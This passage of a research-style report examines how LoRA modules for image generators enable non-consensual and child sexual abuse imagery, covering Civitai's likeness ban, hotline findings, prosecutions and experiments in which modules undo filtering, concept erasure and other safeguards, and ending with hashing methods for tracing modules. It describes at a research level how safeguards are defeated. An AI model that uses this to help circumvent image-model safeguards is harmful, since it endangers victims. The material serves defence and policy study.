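Civitai deleted its likeness modules under pressure from payment companies, after press coverage had failed to get them removed. Reporters had documented the site's role in NCII since 2023, and it had responded with filters on hosted generation and later a ban on requests for real people, but had kept the modules. Tensor.Art restricted its own celebrity content less than two months after Civitai's deletion. The reporting may still have mattered, since it could have drawn the payment companies' attention to these sites, and Maiberg gives some of the credit to both the reporting and the payment companies.

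The case against relying on payment companies starts with the breadth of their demands. By Civitai's account, the January ultimatum concerned all NSFW content, including pictures of invented adults that harmed nobody. The likeness ban came out of negotiations with other firms and covered clothed portraits and political satire as well as material for NCII. Civitai did not name its processor, and the public has only Civitai's side. Neither the women whose likenesses the modules reproduced nor the people who made lawful modules could read any written standard the processor may have had for AI sites, and they had nowhere to appeal.

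Similar decisions by payment companies also hurt lawful adult work. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments to Pornhub in 2020, and 404 Media describes how Stripe's exclusion of sex workers pushes them towards services that take a much larger share of their earnings. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard's treatment of sex workers. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* also criticizes pressure on the games site Itch.io, but treats Civitai differently because people were using its models to harm others. That distinction seems right. A payment company could apply it without excluding a whole industry by publishing a rule against sexual material made without consent, giving reasons for each decision and allowing people to challenge them.

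A card processor also loses its leverage over a site once it cuts the site off. After Civitai lost its card payments, it turned to cryptocurrency and gift cards and planned direct bank transfers for American customers. These were poor replacements, and the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September, according to Civitai. But the site survived and kept most of its adult content.

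Civitai resumed card payments through Stripe that October, but only on Civitai Green. The company presented this as a first step towards software that would let anyone run a Civitai community under their own rules, beyond the reach of any payment processor or government. A ban like the one in May 2025 would then apply only in communities that chose to adopt it. For now, the company has kept its ban on depicting real people, and Civitai remains a major source of other sexual modules. At the end of May 2026, Wang and colleagues counted 10,678 harmful models on Civitai, more than on any of the other seven hubs they searched.

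## What child-protection hotlines have found about modules

Child-protection hotlines start from abuse images found online and only sometimes learn how someone made them, while researchers who study hubs start from the files and have to guess what people do with them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds CSAM and works to get it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that IWF analysts have seen modules trained on pictures of real abuse victims.

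### How analysts find and classify the material

The IWF takes reports from the public. It is also one of the few hotlines in the world with permission to search for CSAM proactively, including on dark-web forums, which people reach through anonymising software. British children can use its Report Remove service to get sexual images of themselves taken off the internet.

IWF analysts judge each item under UK law. If a generated image could pass for a photograph, the law treats it as one, and the IWF adds it to its lists of illegal web addresses and file hashes. Cartoon-like images are also illegal but go on a separate list. According to *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, analysts found 4,586 realistic AI images in 2025 and 81 cartoon-like ones. They grade realistic material by severity, from Category A, which includes rape and sadism, down to Category C.

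IWF analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata shows that it is. They used to notice an airbrushed look in generated images, but by 2025 many were as grainy and badly lit as amateur photographs. Sometimes analysts recognise a fake only because they know the child and know the scene never happened. The IWF therefore warns that its count of AI material may be too low.

It is even harder to tell whether someone used a module. An image's metadata sometimes lists the base model and LoRAs used to make it, but people can remove this before posting. The IWF doesn't publish a breakdown by tool, so readers can't tell from its figures what share of the images were made with modules.

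### What the yearly counts measure

In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which implies that images fell by about a third.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI images | About 7,000 (calculated) | 4,586 | 6,310 |
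| Realistic AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | – |

Some makers may have switched to video, and analysts may have recorded more of the convincing fakes as photographs. But the fall did not last. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026, already well above the total for all of 2025.

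The number of reports grew by 154% in 2025, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Reports and images need not rise together, because one report can contain many images. The number of videos rose by 26,385%. That percentage is so large mainly because there were only 13 videos the year before, but the increase is still real, since analysts went from seeing almost no such videos to seeing thousands.

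AI-generated videos were also more severe. Analysts placed 65% of them in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Still images showed a more mixed pattern. AI images were more likely than others to be in Category A (23% compared with 15%), but also more likely to be in Category C (64% compared with 50%). The IWF concludes that offenders use AI to make more extreme material. That is plausible for videos, although the gap could partly reflect where analysts found the AI and non-AI videos.

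These numbers depend on what people report and where analysts look, so they do not measure how much AI-generated CSAM exists. The IWF cannot see files on private computers or in encrypted chats. It cites a study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol in which at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within a year. Most of those images presumably never reached a hotline. The totals also do not count victims, because one maker can generate hundreds of pictures of the same child. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images from 2025 for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

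### Modules trained on known victims

In December 2025, analysts examined a dark-web forum that offered 202 models. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers or young sports stars. Others were for depicting children's bodies or particular sexual acts. The IWF discusses them alongside LoRAs, so most were probably modules, though some may have been full models.

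The IWF had no authority to test image generators, so its description of the 202 presumably relies on what offenders wrote and the samples they posted. Researchers who count modules on hubs have the same problem. But an uploader on Civitai has good reason to hide that a module is for CSAM, while a member of a forum devoted to abuse wants other members to know.

One known victim is a woman the IWF calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and photographs of the abuse spread widely online. She is now in her twenties. Offenders have since trained LoRAs on those photographs and offered the LoRAs as free downloads, so anyone who has them can generate new scenes of her as a child. Another survivor, whom *The Guardian* called Megan, feared that altered images would make it look as if the abuse had not hurt her.

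These cases are strong evidence that modules harm real people, even though the images can be made without new physical abuse. They also contradict the claim that synthetic CSAM has no victim, at least for material of this kind. The IWF doesn't say how many of its 8,029 items showed known victims, so it is unclear how typical Olivia's case is.

The IWF also argues, on weaker evidence, that viewing AI-generated CSAM may make people more likely to abuse children in person. It cites a 2021 survey of dark-web users in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with children. The survey was about CSAM in general, so it cannot show whether AI-generated images have the same effect. It also cannot show how often such thoughts lead to abuse, and the people who chose to answer may have differed from those who didn't.

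Modules of known victims were already circulating before 2025. The IWF's 2024 report described one offender who shared links to models of 128 different victims, and analysts believe this person is still active. The two figures show that such modules are not isolated experiments, but they do not measure growth from 128 to 202, because the first counts victims in one person's collection and the second counts models of several kinds on one forum.

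Many makers seem to want recognition more than money. One person who trained and shared LoRAs had received more than 3,000 thanks from forum members. But a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reports that offenders sell such models for "significant profits", though it gives no sums. The IWF also found subscription sites that let customers generate pictures from a choice of child models, some clearly based on known victims. Payment companies could cut off a subscription site, but they have no such power over people who give modules away.

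### Open models and online services

Offenders who make CSAM still mostly use openly downloadable models, which they can run privately, according to the IWF. Some dark-web forums ban members who try to make CSAM with cloud services, because other members fear that the police could trace them.

This evidence comes from people who take unusual care to stay anonymous, but others are less cautious. In January 2026 a forum user posted 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool. Three were Category C material under UK law. The IWF could not verify which tool had produced them. Over two months in 2025, analysts handled 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM on a single chatbot website.

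Children who report fakes of themselves have often been targeted without a module. A classmate can use a nudification app, for example, which doesn't require one. In at least two Report Remove cases, someone appeared to have turned an ordinary clothed selfie into a pornographic video. Young people made 420 reports of images they believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. That total includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

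Committed offenders may also come to need modules less. The IWF reports that some newer generators can produce a convincing likeness from one reference picture without extra training. The share of CSAM made with likeness modules could therefore fall even as more of them circulate. Analysts rarely know which tool made an image, so they cannot tell from casework whether this is happening.

### Why Civitai looked clean when forums did not

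Hawkins and colleagues found no model on Civitai that its uploader presented as a way to make photorealistic images of minors. A year after their data ended, the IWF found 202 models on a single forum. These findings are compatible, partly because they concern different kinds of site. Someone who has trained a module on abuse images risks a ban and a report to the authorities by uploading it to a moderated public site, but can expect thanks for sharing it on a dark-web forum.

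Uploaders on public hubs can disguise what they post, and Hawkins and colleagues did not run the files to check. Civitai's records of blocked uploads and removed models suggest that some people tried to upload such files. Wang and colleagues did find models advertised for sexual content involving minors, but they covered eight hubs and a later period, so their count doesn't contradict the earlier finding about Civitai.

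An offender might also combine files that are each lawful and popular on a hub, such as a base model that can draw children and a module for adult pornography, or get a likeness module from a forum and everything else from public sites. In either case, a researcher could search the hub thoroughly and find no listings for CSAM.

The IWF does not trace any of the 202 models to a public hub, so its findings are not evidence that Civitai or Hugging Face hosted them. Files from Civitai may still have played a part in making CSAM, and the absence of open listings on the site is not evidence against this.

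### What prosecutors have charged

The best-known criminal cases have been about images, even when the defendant's tools were central to the story. In 2024 a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for 16 child sexual abuse offences. He used Daz 3D, a program with an AI function, to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. PetaPixel's *Man Jailed for 18 Years for Making AI-Generated Child Abuse Images* (2024) reports that customers paid £80 for a new "character" and then £10 for each image.

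This resembles the trade in likeness modules, since the expensive step was creating a likeness that Nelson could reuse. But Daz 3D is not a LoRA trainer, and customers were buying pictures rather than modules. Nelson's offences included making and distributing indecent images and encouraging the rape of a child, according to ABC News' *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI*. Sussex Police's *Heathfield man sentenced for creating child sex images using AI* (2025) describes a more recent case that also involved creating images.

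According to the Justice Department's *Man arrested for producing, distributing, and possessing AI-generated images of minors*, US prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion to create thousands of realistic images of young children. The charges covered the images and the alleged sending of some to a minor, but not having the generator. A federal appeals court has since ruled that the charge of possessing the images must be dismissed, according to *A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (Hayes, 2026).

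British prosecutors charged people over images because having a module optimised for CSAM was not itself a crime. In May 2026 the government's factsheet still described such models as "not currently illegal" in the UK, and the offence that the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates for them did not take effect immediately. Police who found a module could use it only as evidence of how someone had made illegal images. The IWF notes that no US federal law explicitly bans such generators either. A lack of convictions over modules is therefore weak evidence of how many offenders have them.

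### Why outsiders rarely test for this capability

Anyone in the UK who runs a suspicious module to find out whether it can produce CSAM risks creating CSAM, which is a crime with only narrow defences, for example for criminal investigations and the intelligence agencies. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a British government announcement, acknowledges that this liability prevents developers from testing their own models. A government memorandum published by the UK Parliament adds that developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked. Even the IWF, which is allowed to view and keep CSAM, could not test whether the chatbots it investigated had generated the images on their website.

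In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting "authorised testers" do this work. The testers would include technology companies and child-safety charities, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Ministers can make regulations that name the testers and allow them to possess CSAM generators for this work. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for an expert group to protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers' wellbeing.

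Authorised testers could estimate what share of a hub's modules can produce CSAM, which neither hub studies nor hotline casework can do. They could take a random sample of modules, run each one with a suitable base model and count how many produced CSAM. The estimate would cover the whole hub, including modules with harmless labels. The tests would also show how often the base model could already produce such images without the module.

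The scheme has limits. The IWF points out that no law requires companies to test their models before release or to share the results. Tests before release also can't cover modules that users make afterwards. Testing modules one at a time is not enough because people combine them, and a collection of 1,000 contains 499,500 possible pairs. British authorisation also would not protect someone working in the United States, where the legal obstacle that Meta described to Thorn would remain.

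## Experiments on whether modules undo base-model safeguards

Most researchers can't legally test whether a module produces CSAM, but they can run controlled experiments with other subjects. They take a base model with a known safeguard, add a module or train the model further, and count how often the subject that the safeguard is meant to block appears.

Base-model safeguards come in five main kinds, and they sit in different places.

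| Safeguard | Where it sits | What a user who holds the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Add the knowledge with a module |
| Concept erasure | In the weights, as an edit | Offset the edit, sometimes by accident |
| Training to refuse | In the weights, as learned behaviour | Probably weaken it with further training |
| Prompt and output filters | In software around the model | Run the model without them |
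| Licence terms | In a legal document | Ignore them, at some legal risk |

### Why a module can cancel an earlier edit

Concept erasure means editing a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen subject. If E is the change the edit makes to the original weights W, and M is the correction a LoRA adds, the generator ends up using:

W′ = W + E + M

Nothing in this sum prevents a module from offsetting E, the change made by erasure. If erasure lowers one weight from 10 to 6 and a module later raises it by 3, the weight becomes 9, close to its original value. No single weight represents nudity or an actress's face, so real edits are spread over many weights, but the same arithmetic applies to each.

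*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) studied this mathematically in a simplified, linear model. In that model, some of the erased subject must return whenever later training pushes the weights even slightly in a direction the erasure had suppressed. The amount may be too small to notice, so the result doesn't mean that every module is dangerous, but it explains how a module unrelated to the erased subject can weaken a safeguard.

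A module can get past a safeguard in three ways, which raise different questions for a hub. It can add something the base model never contained, such as a private person's face. It can restore something the developer withheld or suppressed, such as nudity. Or it can weaken the safeguard by accident while adding something harmless, such as a cartoon style, in which case its maker has done nothing wrong and may not know it happened.

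### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data removes pictures of a subject before training, so the model learns little or nothing about it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) explains that removing only the abuse images is not enough to prevent CSAM, because a generator can combine innocent pictures of children with adult pornography. Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing images of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content.

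Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* by training models from scratch, using the design of the first Stable Diffusion generation. They used two collections of captioned pictures, one of 2.3 million and one of 34.3 million. For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on only those in which an automatic detector found no children. They then asked the models for a child wearing glasses, a harmless substitute for a child in a sexual scene, and had people judge the results.

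The detector caught about 94% of the child pictures in the smaller collection and 87% in the larger one, missing roughly 10,000 and 519,000 respectively. In a sample from the smaller collection, it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that showed people but no children, so a developer who used it would lose a lot of ordinary material.

To measure how much harder filtering made the task, the researchers calculated the smallest number of attempts, n, that would give a 95% chance of at least one success:

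1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

Here r is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If r is 23%, for example, n is 12. The filtered models needed 12 attempts for the smaller collection and 9 for the larger. Since a graphics card makes a picture in seconds, this is a very small obstacle. But filtering did change the apparent age of the children in the pictures, who looked about 15 on average, compared with between 7 and 8 in pictures from the unfiltered models.

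The researchers then trained a LoRA for each filtered model on ordinary pictures of children, which restored most of the capability that filtering had removed. With the LoRA, the model for the larger collection needed no more attempts than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed one more. The average apparent age fell to about 10 for one model and 11 for the other.

Filtering made no measurable difference when the goal was to reproduce a specific person's face. Creţu and colleagues used DreamBooth, which teaches a model one subject from a few pictures, on three child actors who became famous after the training pictures had been collected. Raters were about as confident that they were looking at the right child whether or not the base model had been filtered. With only ten pictures per child from each model, the test could have missed a moderate difference. But the result makes sense,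 because the user's own photographs supply the face. Creţu and colleagues did not publish the actors' names or pictures, and acknowledge that they should ideally have sought consent.

Better detectors would not solve the problem either. To simulate perfect filtering, the researchers chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. Prompts alone could not get the model to draw it, but after they added a LoRA trained on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. Sprigatito was easier to add because it is a cartoon cat, and the model could already draw cartoons and cats. But a general-purpose generator can also draw a wide range of human faces, so a new person should not be much harder to add.

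Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. The claim about open models is a strong one to base on tests of small models and a picture of a child in glasses, which is much simpler than a sexual scene. They acknowledge that a model's ability to produce the two may differ. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, still treats as an open question whether removing, say, 99.9% of the abuse images from a training set would be enough.

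Kamachee and colleagues are more positive and call image models a "success story" for data filtering, mainly because there are few sexual modules for Stable Diffusion's second generation. They concede that filtering can be insufficient, as with the video model Wan. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success, since Creţu and colleagues ask whether a determined person can get past the filter, while Kamachee and colleagues look at what large numbers of users actually did. A filter that a determined person can get past can still reduce abuse.

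Hubs affect how much it reduces abuse. Creţu and colleagues express the time someone needs to get an unwanted picture as:

T = t₁ + t₂Q

Here t₁ is the time spent adapting the model, t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts. Filtering increases Q. Someone who trains a module spends t₁ to bring Q back down. If they upload the module to a hub, t₁ for everyone else is only the time it takes to download a file. One person's work then undoes the developer's safeguard for thousands of people, most of whom might never have trained a module themselves. This is a good reason to hold a hub responsible for distributing modules that undo safeguards, even though it did not build the base model.

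Many users want modules that restore nudity for lawful pictures of invented adults, so a hub should not necessarily delete them all. Civitai has made some models available only for hosted generation, and it could do the same with the modules that are easiest to combine with a real person's likeness. Hubs also choose which base models to offer. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that many older models without this kind of filtering are still easy to obtain, and someone who downloads one doesn't need a module to restore what a newer model lacks.

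### Concept erasure

Erasure is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and a developer can use it after discovering a problem. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities from version 1.4, trained the model further on pictures of other celebrities, and used recognition software to check whether it generated the erased ones again.

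When celebrities were erased with a method called ESD, the software recognised them in 14% of pictures before the extra training and 95% afterwards. The figure rose from 0% to 69% with EraseDiff, from 4% to 39% with MACE, and only from 0.1% to 0.4% with UCE. How well the erasure lasts therefore depends heavily on the method, at least when the later training has a different aim.

For violence, self-harm and other unsafe content, the share of unsafe pictures with UCE barely rose, from 65% to 67%, but 65% is already high for a model that is supposed to have had this content erased. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) also found that objects erased with UCE or ESD came back in convincing detail after light training designed to revive them. A method can therefore withstand unrelated training and still fail against a module made to restore the erased subject.

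In some of Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, erased objects came back unprompted. One model produced a car when asked for an aeroplane, even though cars had been erased from it. An ordinary user who adds a harmless module might therefore get a disturbing picture from an innocent prompt.

More recent erasure methods are better at surviving harmless modules. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in seven ways and then trained a LoRA for each version on four photographs of a dog. They tested the models with ordinary prompts and with hostile prompts that software had optimised to get around the erasure. The table gives the share of prompts that produced nudity.

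| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts, before → after | Hostile prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% → 57% | 76% → 87% |
| UCE | 28% → 53% | 86% → 90% |
| FMN | 52% → 70% | 94% → 92% |
| SPM | 44% → 52% | 92% → 95% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% → 25% | 12% → 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% → 14% | 38% → 40% |
| SHACE | 2% → 4% | 14% → 26% |

The detector counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as well as breasts and genitals, so these figures are not rates of pornography. But it used the same standard before and after, so the increases are still informative. Co-Erasing is the most worrying case, because a developer who tested it only at release would have thought it nearly perfect, yet four pictures of a dog were enough to undo much of it.

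Li, Xiong and colleagues developed SHACE, a method based on attention heads, small units that control which parts of the prompt influence which parts of the picture. They found that some heads tend to return to their original behaviour after further training, so an edit stored in them is easily lost. SHACE leaves 30 of these heads alone and makes the edit elsewhere.

The method works well, but it is less clear that it works for the reason given. When the researchers erased guns without protecting any heads, the success rate of ordinary prompts rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth training on the dog. With SHACE it rose only to 6%. But protecting 30 randomly chosen heads worked just as well, with a rise from 2% to 4%. SHACE was clearly better against hostile prompts, 16% of which succeeded after training, compared with 42% for the random heads, though most of that gap existed before training.

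Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor existing methods of this kind can guarantee protection against someone who trains on the erased subject itself. People make sexual modules this way, so these results mainly offer hope for preventing modules from undoing safeguards by accident.

A hub can't tell from the name, previews or training pictures that a dog LoRA weakens a safeguard. It would have to run the module with each erased base model and compare the results with those of the base model alone. One picture from each would not be enough, because *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) shows that an erased model can seem safe when testers start from one pattern of random noise but produce the erased subject from others, even without a module. Testers who didn't check the base model alone could blame a module for a failure that was already there.

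It would be unfair to punish the makers of harmless modules that weaken an erasure edit, and banning every module with that effect could remove many harmless ones. A hub that runs a base model and its add-on modules on its own servers can check the finished images instead. It should not assume that the base model's safety tests still apply after a user has loaded three modules.

### Safety modules attached afterwards

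Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, found a simple way to prevent much of the accidental damage. They put the safeguard in a LoRA of its own, trained the user's LoRA without it, and attached both when generating pictures. The weights are then:

W′ = W + S + M

S is the safety module and M is the user's. The sum has the same form as the one for concept erasure, but M was trained differently. If S is present during training, M can learn to cancel it. Kim and colleagues saw the rate of unsafe pictures rise early in training, before the model had learned the new style. M can't learn to cancel S if S is absent during training.

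The tests trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three sets of harmless cartoon pictures and used prompts that tended to produce nudity. With a safety module based on ESD, 4.5% of pictures showed exposed body parts before the cartoon training. That rose to an average of 17.1% when the module was in place during training, but only to 6.1% when it was attached afterwards. With SDD, another erasure method, the rate rose from 3.7% to 29.1% when the module was in place during training and fell to 1.8% when it was attached afterwards.

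The damage also depends on how the developer made the original edit, so not every module undoes every erasure. When Kim and colleagues applied ESD by retraining the whole model, adding a Pokémon LoRA barely changed the share of unsafe pictures, which went from 9.2% to 8.9%. The share rose from 3.9% to 20.0% when the edit was itself a LoRA.

This approach suits hosted generation. Modules trained on the ordinary base model are already trained without a safety module, so a hub could add one whenever a user loads them. Civitai's semi-permeable membranes, also LoRA-like additions, seem to follow a similar idea. But Kim and colleagues tested only harmless modules. A module trained on pornography would work directly against the safety module, and the outcome would depend on which was stronger. Someone running the files at home could also leave the safety module out.

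### Immunisation

Immunisation tries to make the base model itself a bad starting point for harmful training. Zheng and Yeh introduced the idea for text-to-image models in *IMMA* (2023). The developer has to solve one problem inside another. The inner problem is the one a module maker would face:

M*(W) = the module M that minimises L(W + M)

L measures how badly the model reproduces the unwanted subject, so the maker wants it low. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights W that keep L(W + M*(W)) high and still produce good pictures of other things. In practice, the developer simulates some harmful training, adjusts the weights to make that training less successful, and repeats.

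IMMA was designed to stop people from restoring erased subjects and from teaching a model new, personalised ones. *GIFT* (2025) developed the approach further for objects, artistic styles and explicit content, and placed more emphasis on preserving the model's ability to make safe pictures. Its evaluation covers LoRA and DreamBooth.

Other researchers have tried to slow harmful training by reshaping the error it has to reduce, which can be pictured as a landscape where training moves downhill. Earlier work tried to make the landscape curve very unevenly, so that an efficient route downhill would be harder to find. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that training can still progress quickly if the ground near the starting point is steep, and proposes flattening that area as well.

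Immunisation has so far been unreliable. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods, including IMMA, and found that protection weakened substantially, and in many cases nearly disappeared, outside the conditions it was built for.

Even a reliable method would not protect a private individual, such as a schoolteacher, whose photographs the developer has never had, because the developer has to decide in advance which subjects to protect. Immunising a model against learning any new face would stop people from making modules of themselves. Immunisation of a base model therefore gives a hub little reason to relax its checks on likeness modules.

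### Training a model to refuse

Unlike a chatbot, which can turn down a request in words, a text-to-image generator normally has to return some picture, so training it to refuse usually means training it to produce a tamer one. Developers can do this by training the model further on carefully chosen images or on people's preferences.

The best evidence on whether modules undo a base model's safeguards comes from Flux, and it is fairly weak. Kim and colleagues trained a LoRA for FLUX.1 [dev] on Pokémon pictures. Before training, only 3% of the model's pictures contained an artist's signature, even though the prompts asked for one. Afterwards 25% did, although the training pictures contained no signatures. The researchers also show examples in which the adapted model produced more nudity, but they do not say how often this happened.

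Kim and colleagues think the module reactivated knowledge that the developer's later training had suppressed. That is plausible, but Black Forest Labs had not disclosed what safety training it had done. The original model may have omitted signatures for some other reason, and omitting them is not a safety measure. Kim and colleagues also cite stronger evidence from language models, where ordinary further training has weakened learned refusals. Image models may well have the same problem, though not necessarily to the same degree.

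Image editors would be a better test because some of them refuse requests. Most of the open ones in the AI Forensics test did not, which leaves few refusals for a module to undo. When Google's and OpenAI's services refuse, an outsider can't tell whether the model learned to refuse or a separate filter blocked the request. If a company released the weights of such an editor, people could run it without the filter, leaving only any refusal the model had learned.

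### Filters and licence terms

Prompt and output filters are separate programs that someone running an open model at home can leave out, so a module doesn't need to defeat them. Cui and colleagues found that the main models behind the sexual fakes on 4chan were all ones that people could run this way.

On a hub's own servers, the user does not have that choice. A check on the finished picture also has a big advantage over safeguards in the weights, because it works the same way whichever modules the user has loaded and whether the nudity came from the base model, a sexual module or an accident. It still cannot determine whether the person shown consented, so a site that allows nudity needs another way to protect real people.

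Some newer filters act before the picture exists. *SafeRedir* (2026) describes one that changes the numbers representing a prompt to steer the generator away from unsafe subjects. It was trained on pictures made in 50 noise-removal steps and kept a forgetting rate of at least 97% when tested with between 25 and 250. This is useful for a hub because hosted services often let users change the number of steps. A module could still link an innocent word to a sexual picture, so checking the output as well would be sensible.

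Control over the servers does not prevent abuse unless the operator also uses effective filters. Kamachee and colleagues, for example, cite an estimate that Grok's image editor produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the height of its misuse. Similarly, a hub that runs open models without checking their outputs could stop many abusive images but has chosen not to.

Adding a module does not change what a base model's licence prohibits, but a licence cannot stop a computer from making a picture. To enforce it, the developer has to identify violators and be able to reach them, which is hard with an anonymous user at home and much easier with a hub. A change to Stability AI's policy led Civitai to plan to remove the company's core models from its generator, but people who already had copies could keep running them. So licences, like filters, have most of their practical effect on hosted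 services.

### Whether safeguards are worth having if modules can defeat them

The case against relying on safeguards in open weights is strong. People have removed safeguards from open models, and *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that the resulting versions are widely available. Once one person removes the safeguards and shares the result, everyone else can download it. Safeguards can also give a developer false confidence, as the dog experiment shows, or make a model worse at ordinary tasks. After Creţu and colleagues filtered children out of the training images, the model trained on the larger collection was worse at drawing playgrounds and more likely to make women look like figures in a painting.

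Many people never look for a way around a safeguard. Someone who downloads a generator to illustrate a story benefits if it doesn't produce nudity unprompted, and a teenager who wants to make a fake of a classmate may give up if the first tool doesn't work. Safeguards also force people who want abusive pictures to find a suitable module, get it to work with the right base model, and perhaps train a new one when a new model comes out. These obstacles won't stop a committed offender. They could still prevent a lot of abuse by less determined people, although laboratory experiments can't measure how much.

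The size of that benefit depends on what else is available. If a developer releases a filtered model and a hub offers an unfiltered one alongside it, people who want sexual pictures will choose the unfiltered one. If the hub also ranks the best restoring module first, the filtered model adds little protection. Kamachee and colleagues argue that adapted versions contribute heavily to the misuse of open models. Developers could take that as an excuse, but it is also a reason for them to release models that are harder to adapt for abuse, and for hubs to be careful about which adaptations they promote.

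The base model can sometimes make the same pictures without a module, as the modest differences in Wang and colleagues' tests suggest. Deleting a module that adds almost nothing will not achieve much, and the hub should consider restricting the base model. A hub has a much weaker case for keeping a module on these grounds if the module turns rare safeguard failures into reliable ones. Hubs can check this for lawful test subjects by trying to make the same pictures with and without the module.

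The reply does not work for a private person's likeness. The base model never contained that person's face, so its developer had nothing to filter out or erase. A hub can do nothing about a module that its maker keeps private, but once the maker uploads it, the hub decides whether other people can download it.

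## Identifying a module and tracing its origin

After a hub removes a module, it has to recognise the file if somebody uploads it again. It also has to work out what unfamiliar modules can produce, and a victim or a police officer may want to know which module made a particular picture. Each problem needs its own methods. Software can recognise an exact copy with near certainty, and in small tests it has done well at working out what a module can produce, but it can rarely identify the module behind a picture once someone has stripped the picture's metadata.

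### File hashes and what they miss

A file hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a standard method, gives a file of any size a 64-character code. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter, or one of the millions of numbers in a module, alters the whole code.

Two different files practically never get the same code by chance, so a match is very strong evidence that they are identical. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), a study of LoRAs for language models, prints the start of each file's code (61ce8bc065cec30a for a 160-megabyte file) so other researchers can check that they have the same version. Renaming a file doesn't change its code, as the Hugging Face copies of modules deleted from Civitai showed.

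But a hash stops matching as soon as someone changes the file, even if the module still makes the same pictures. Many module files begin with notes about how the maker trained them, and deleting one note produces a new hash. So does saving the weights at lower precision. The generator uses only the product BA from a LoRA, so someone can also double every number in B and halve every number in A, which changes the file but leaves the pictures exactly the same.

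Sites can look for known abuse images with Microsoft's PhotoDNA. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) describes how it converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, applies a filter, divides it into parts and takes measurements. Similar pictures have similar measurements, so a resized copy can still match. According to Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, platforms have no equivalent mechanism for finding and removing models built to make non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of an identifiable victim.

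### Comparing the weights themselves

One way to catch altered copies is to compare what two LoRAs add to the base model. A program multiplies out BA for every matrix, writes all the results as one long list of numbers, and measures how closely two such lists, x and y, point in the same direction:

cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σᵢ xᵢ² · √Σᵢ yᵢ²)

The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, because the second is double the first. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Doubling B and halving A doesn't change the score, because their product stays the same. Making the whole LoRA stronger or weaker doesn't change it either.

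Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, tested this measure on LoRAs for seven versions of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, with each version adapted to sort pictures from eight datasets. LoRAs trained for the same task on different base models scored close to 0, while LoRAs trained separately on the same base model tended to resemble each other. The researchers could therefore identify a LoRA's base model by comparing the LoRA with reference LoRAs. They could also detect a LoRA they had on record after it had been added to several others.

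That second result may not carry over to image hubs. The main test combined LoRAs from different base models, which are easy to tell apart because their scores are near zero. People who merge image modules normally combine ones made for the same base. Two makers who independently train modules of the same actress might also end up with similar weights, so a high score doesn't prove copying. Mistaking one module for a copy of the other would matter little to a hub that bans modules of real people, because it would want to remove both. It would matter much more if an illustrator accused another of stealing a style module.

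### Recovering a model's family tree

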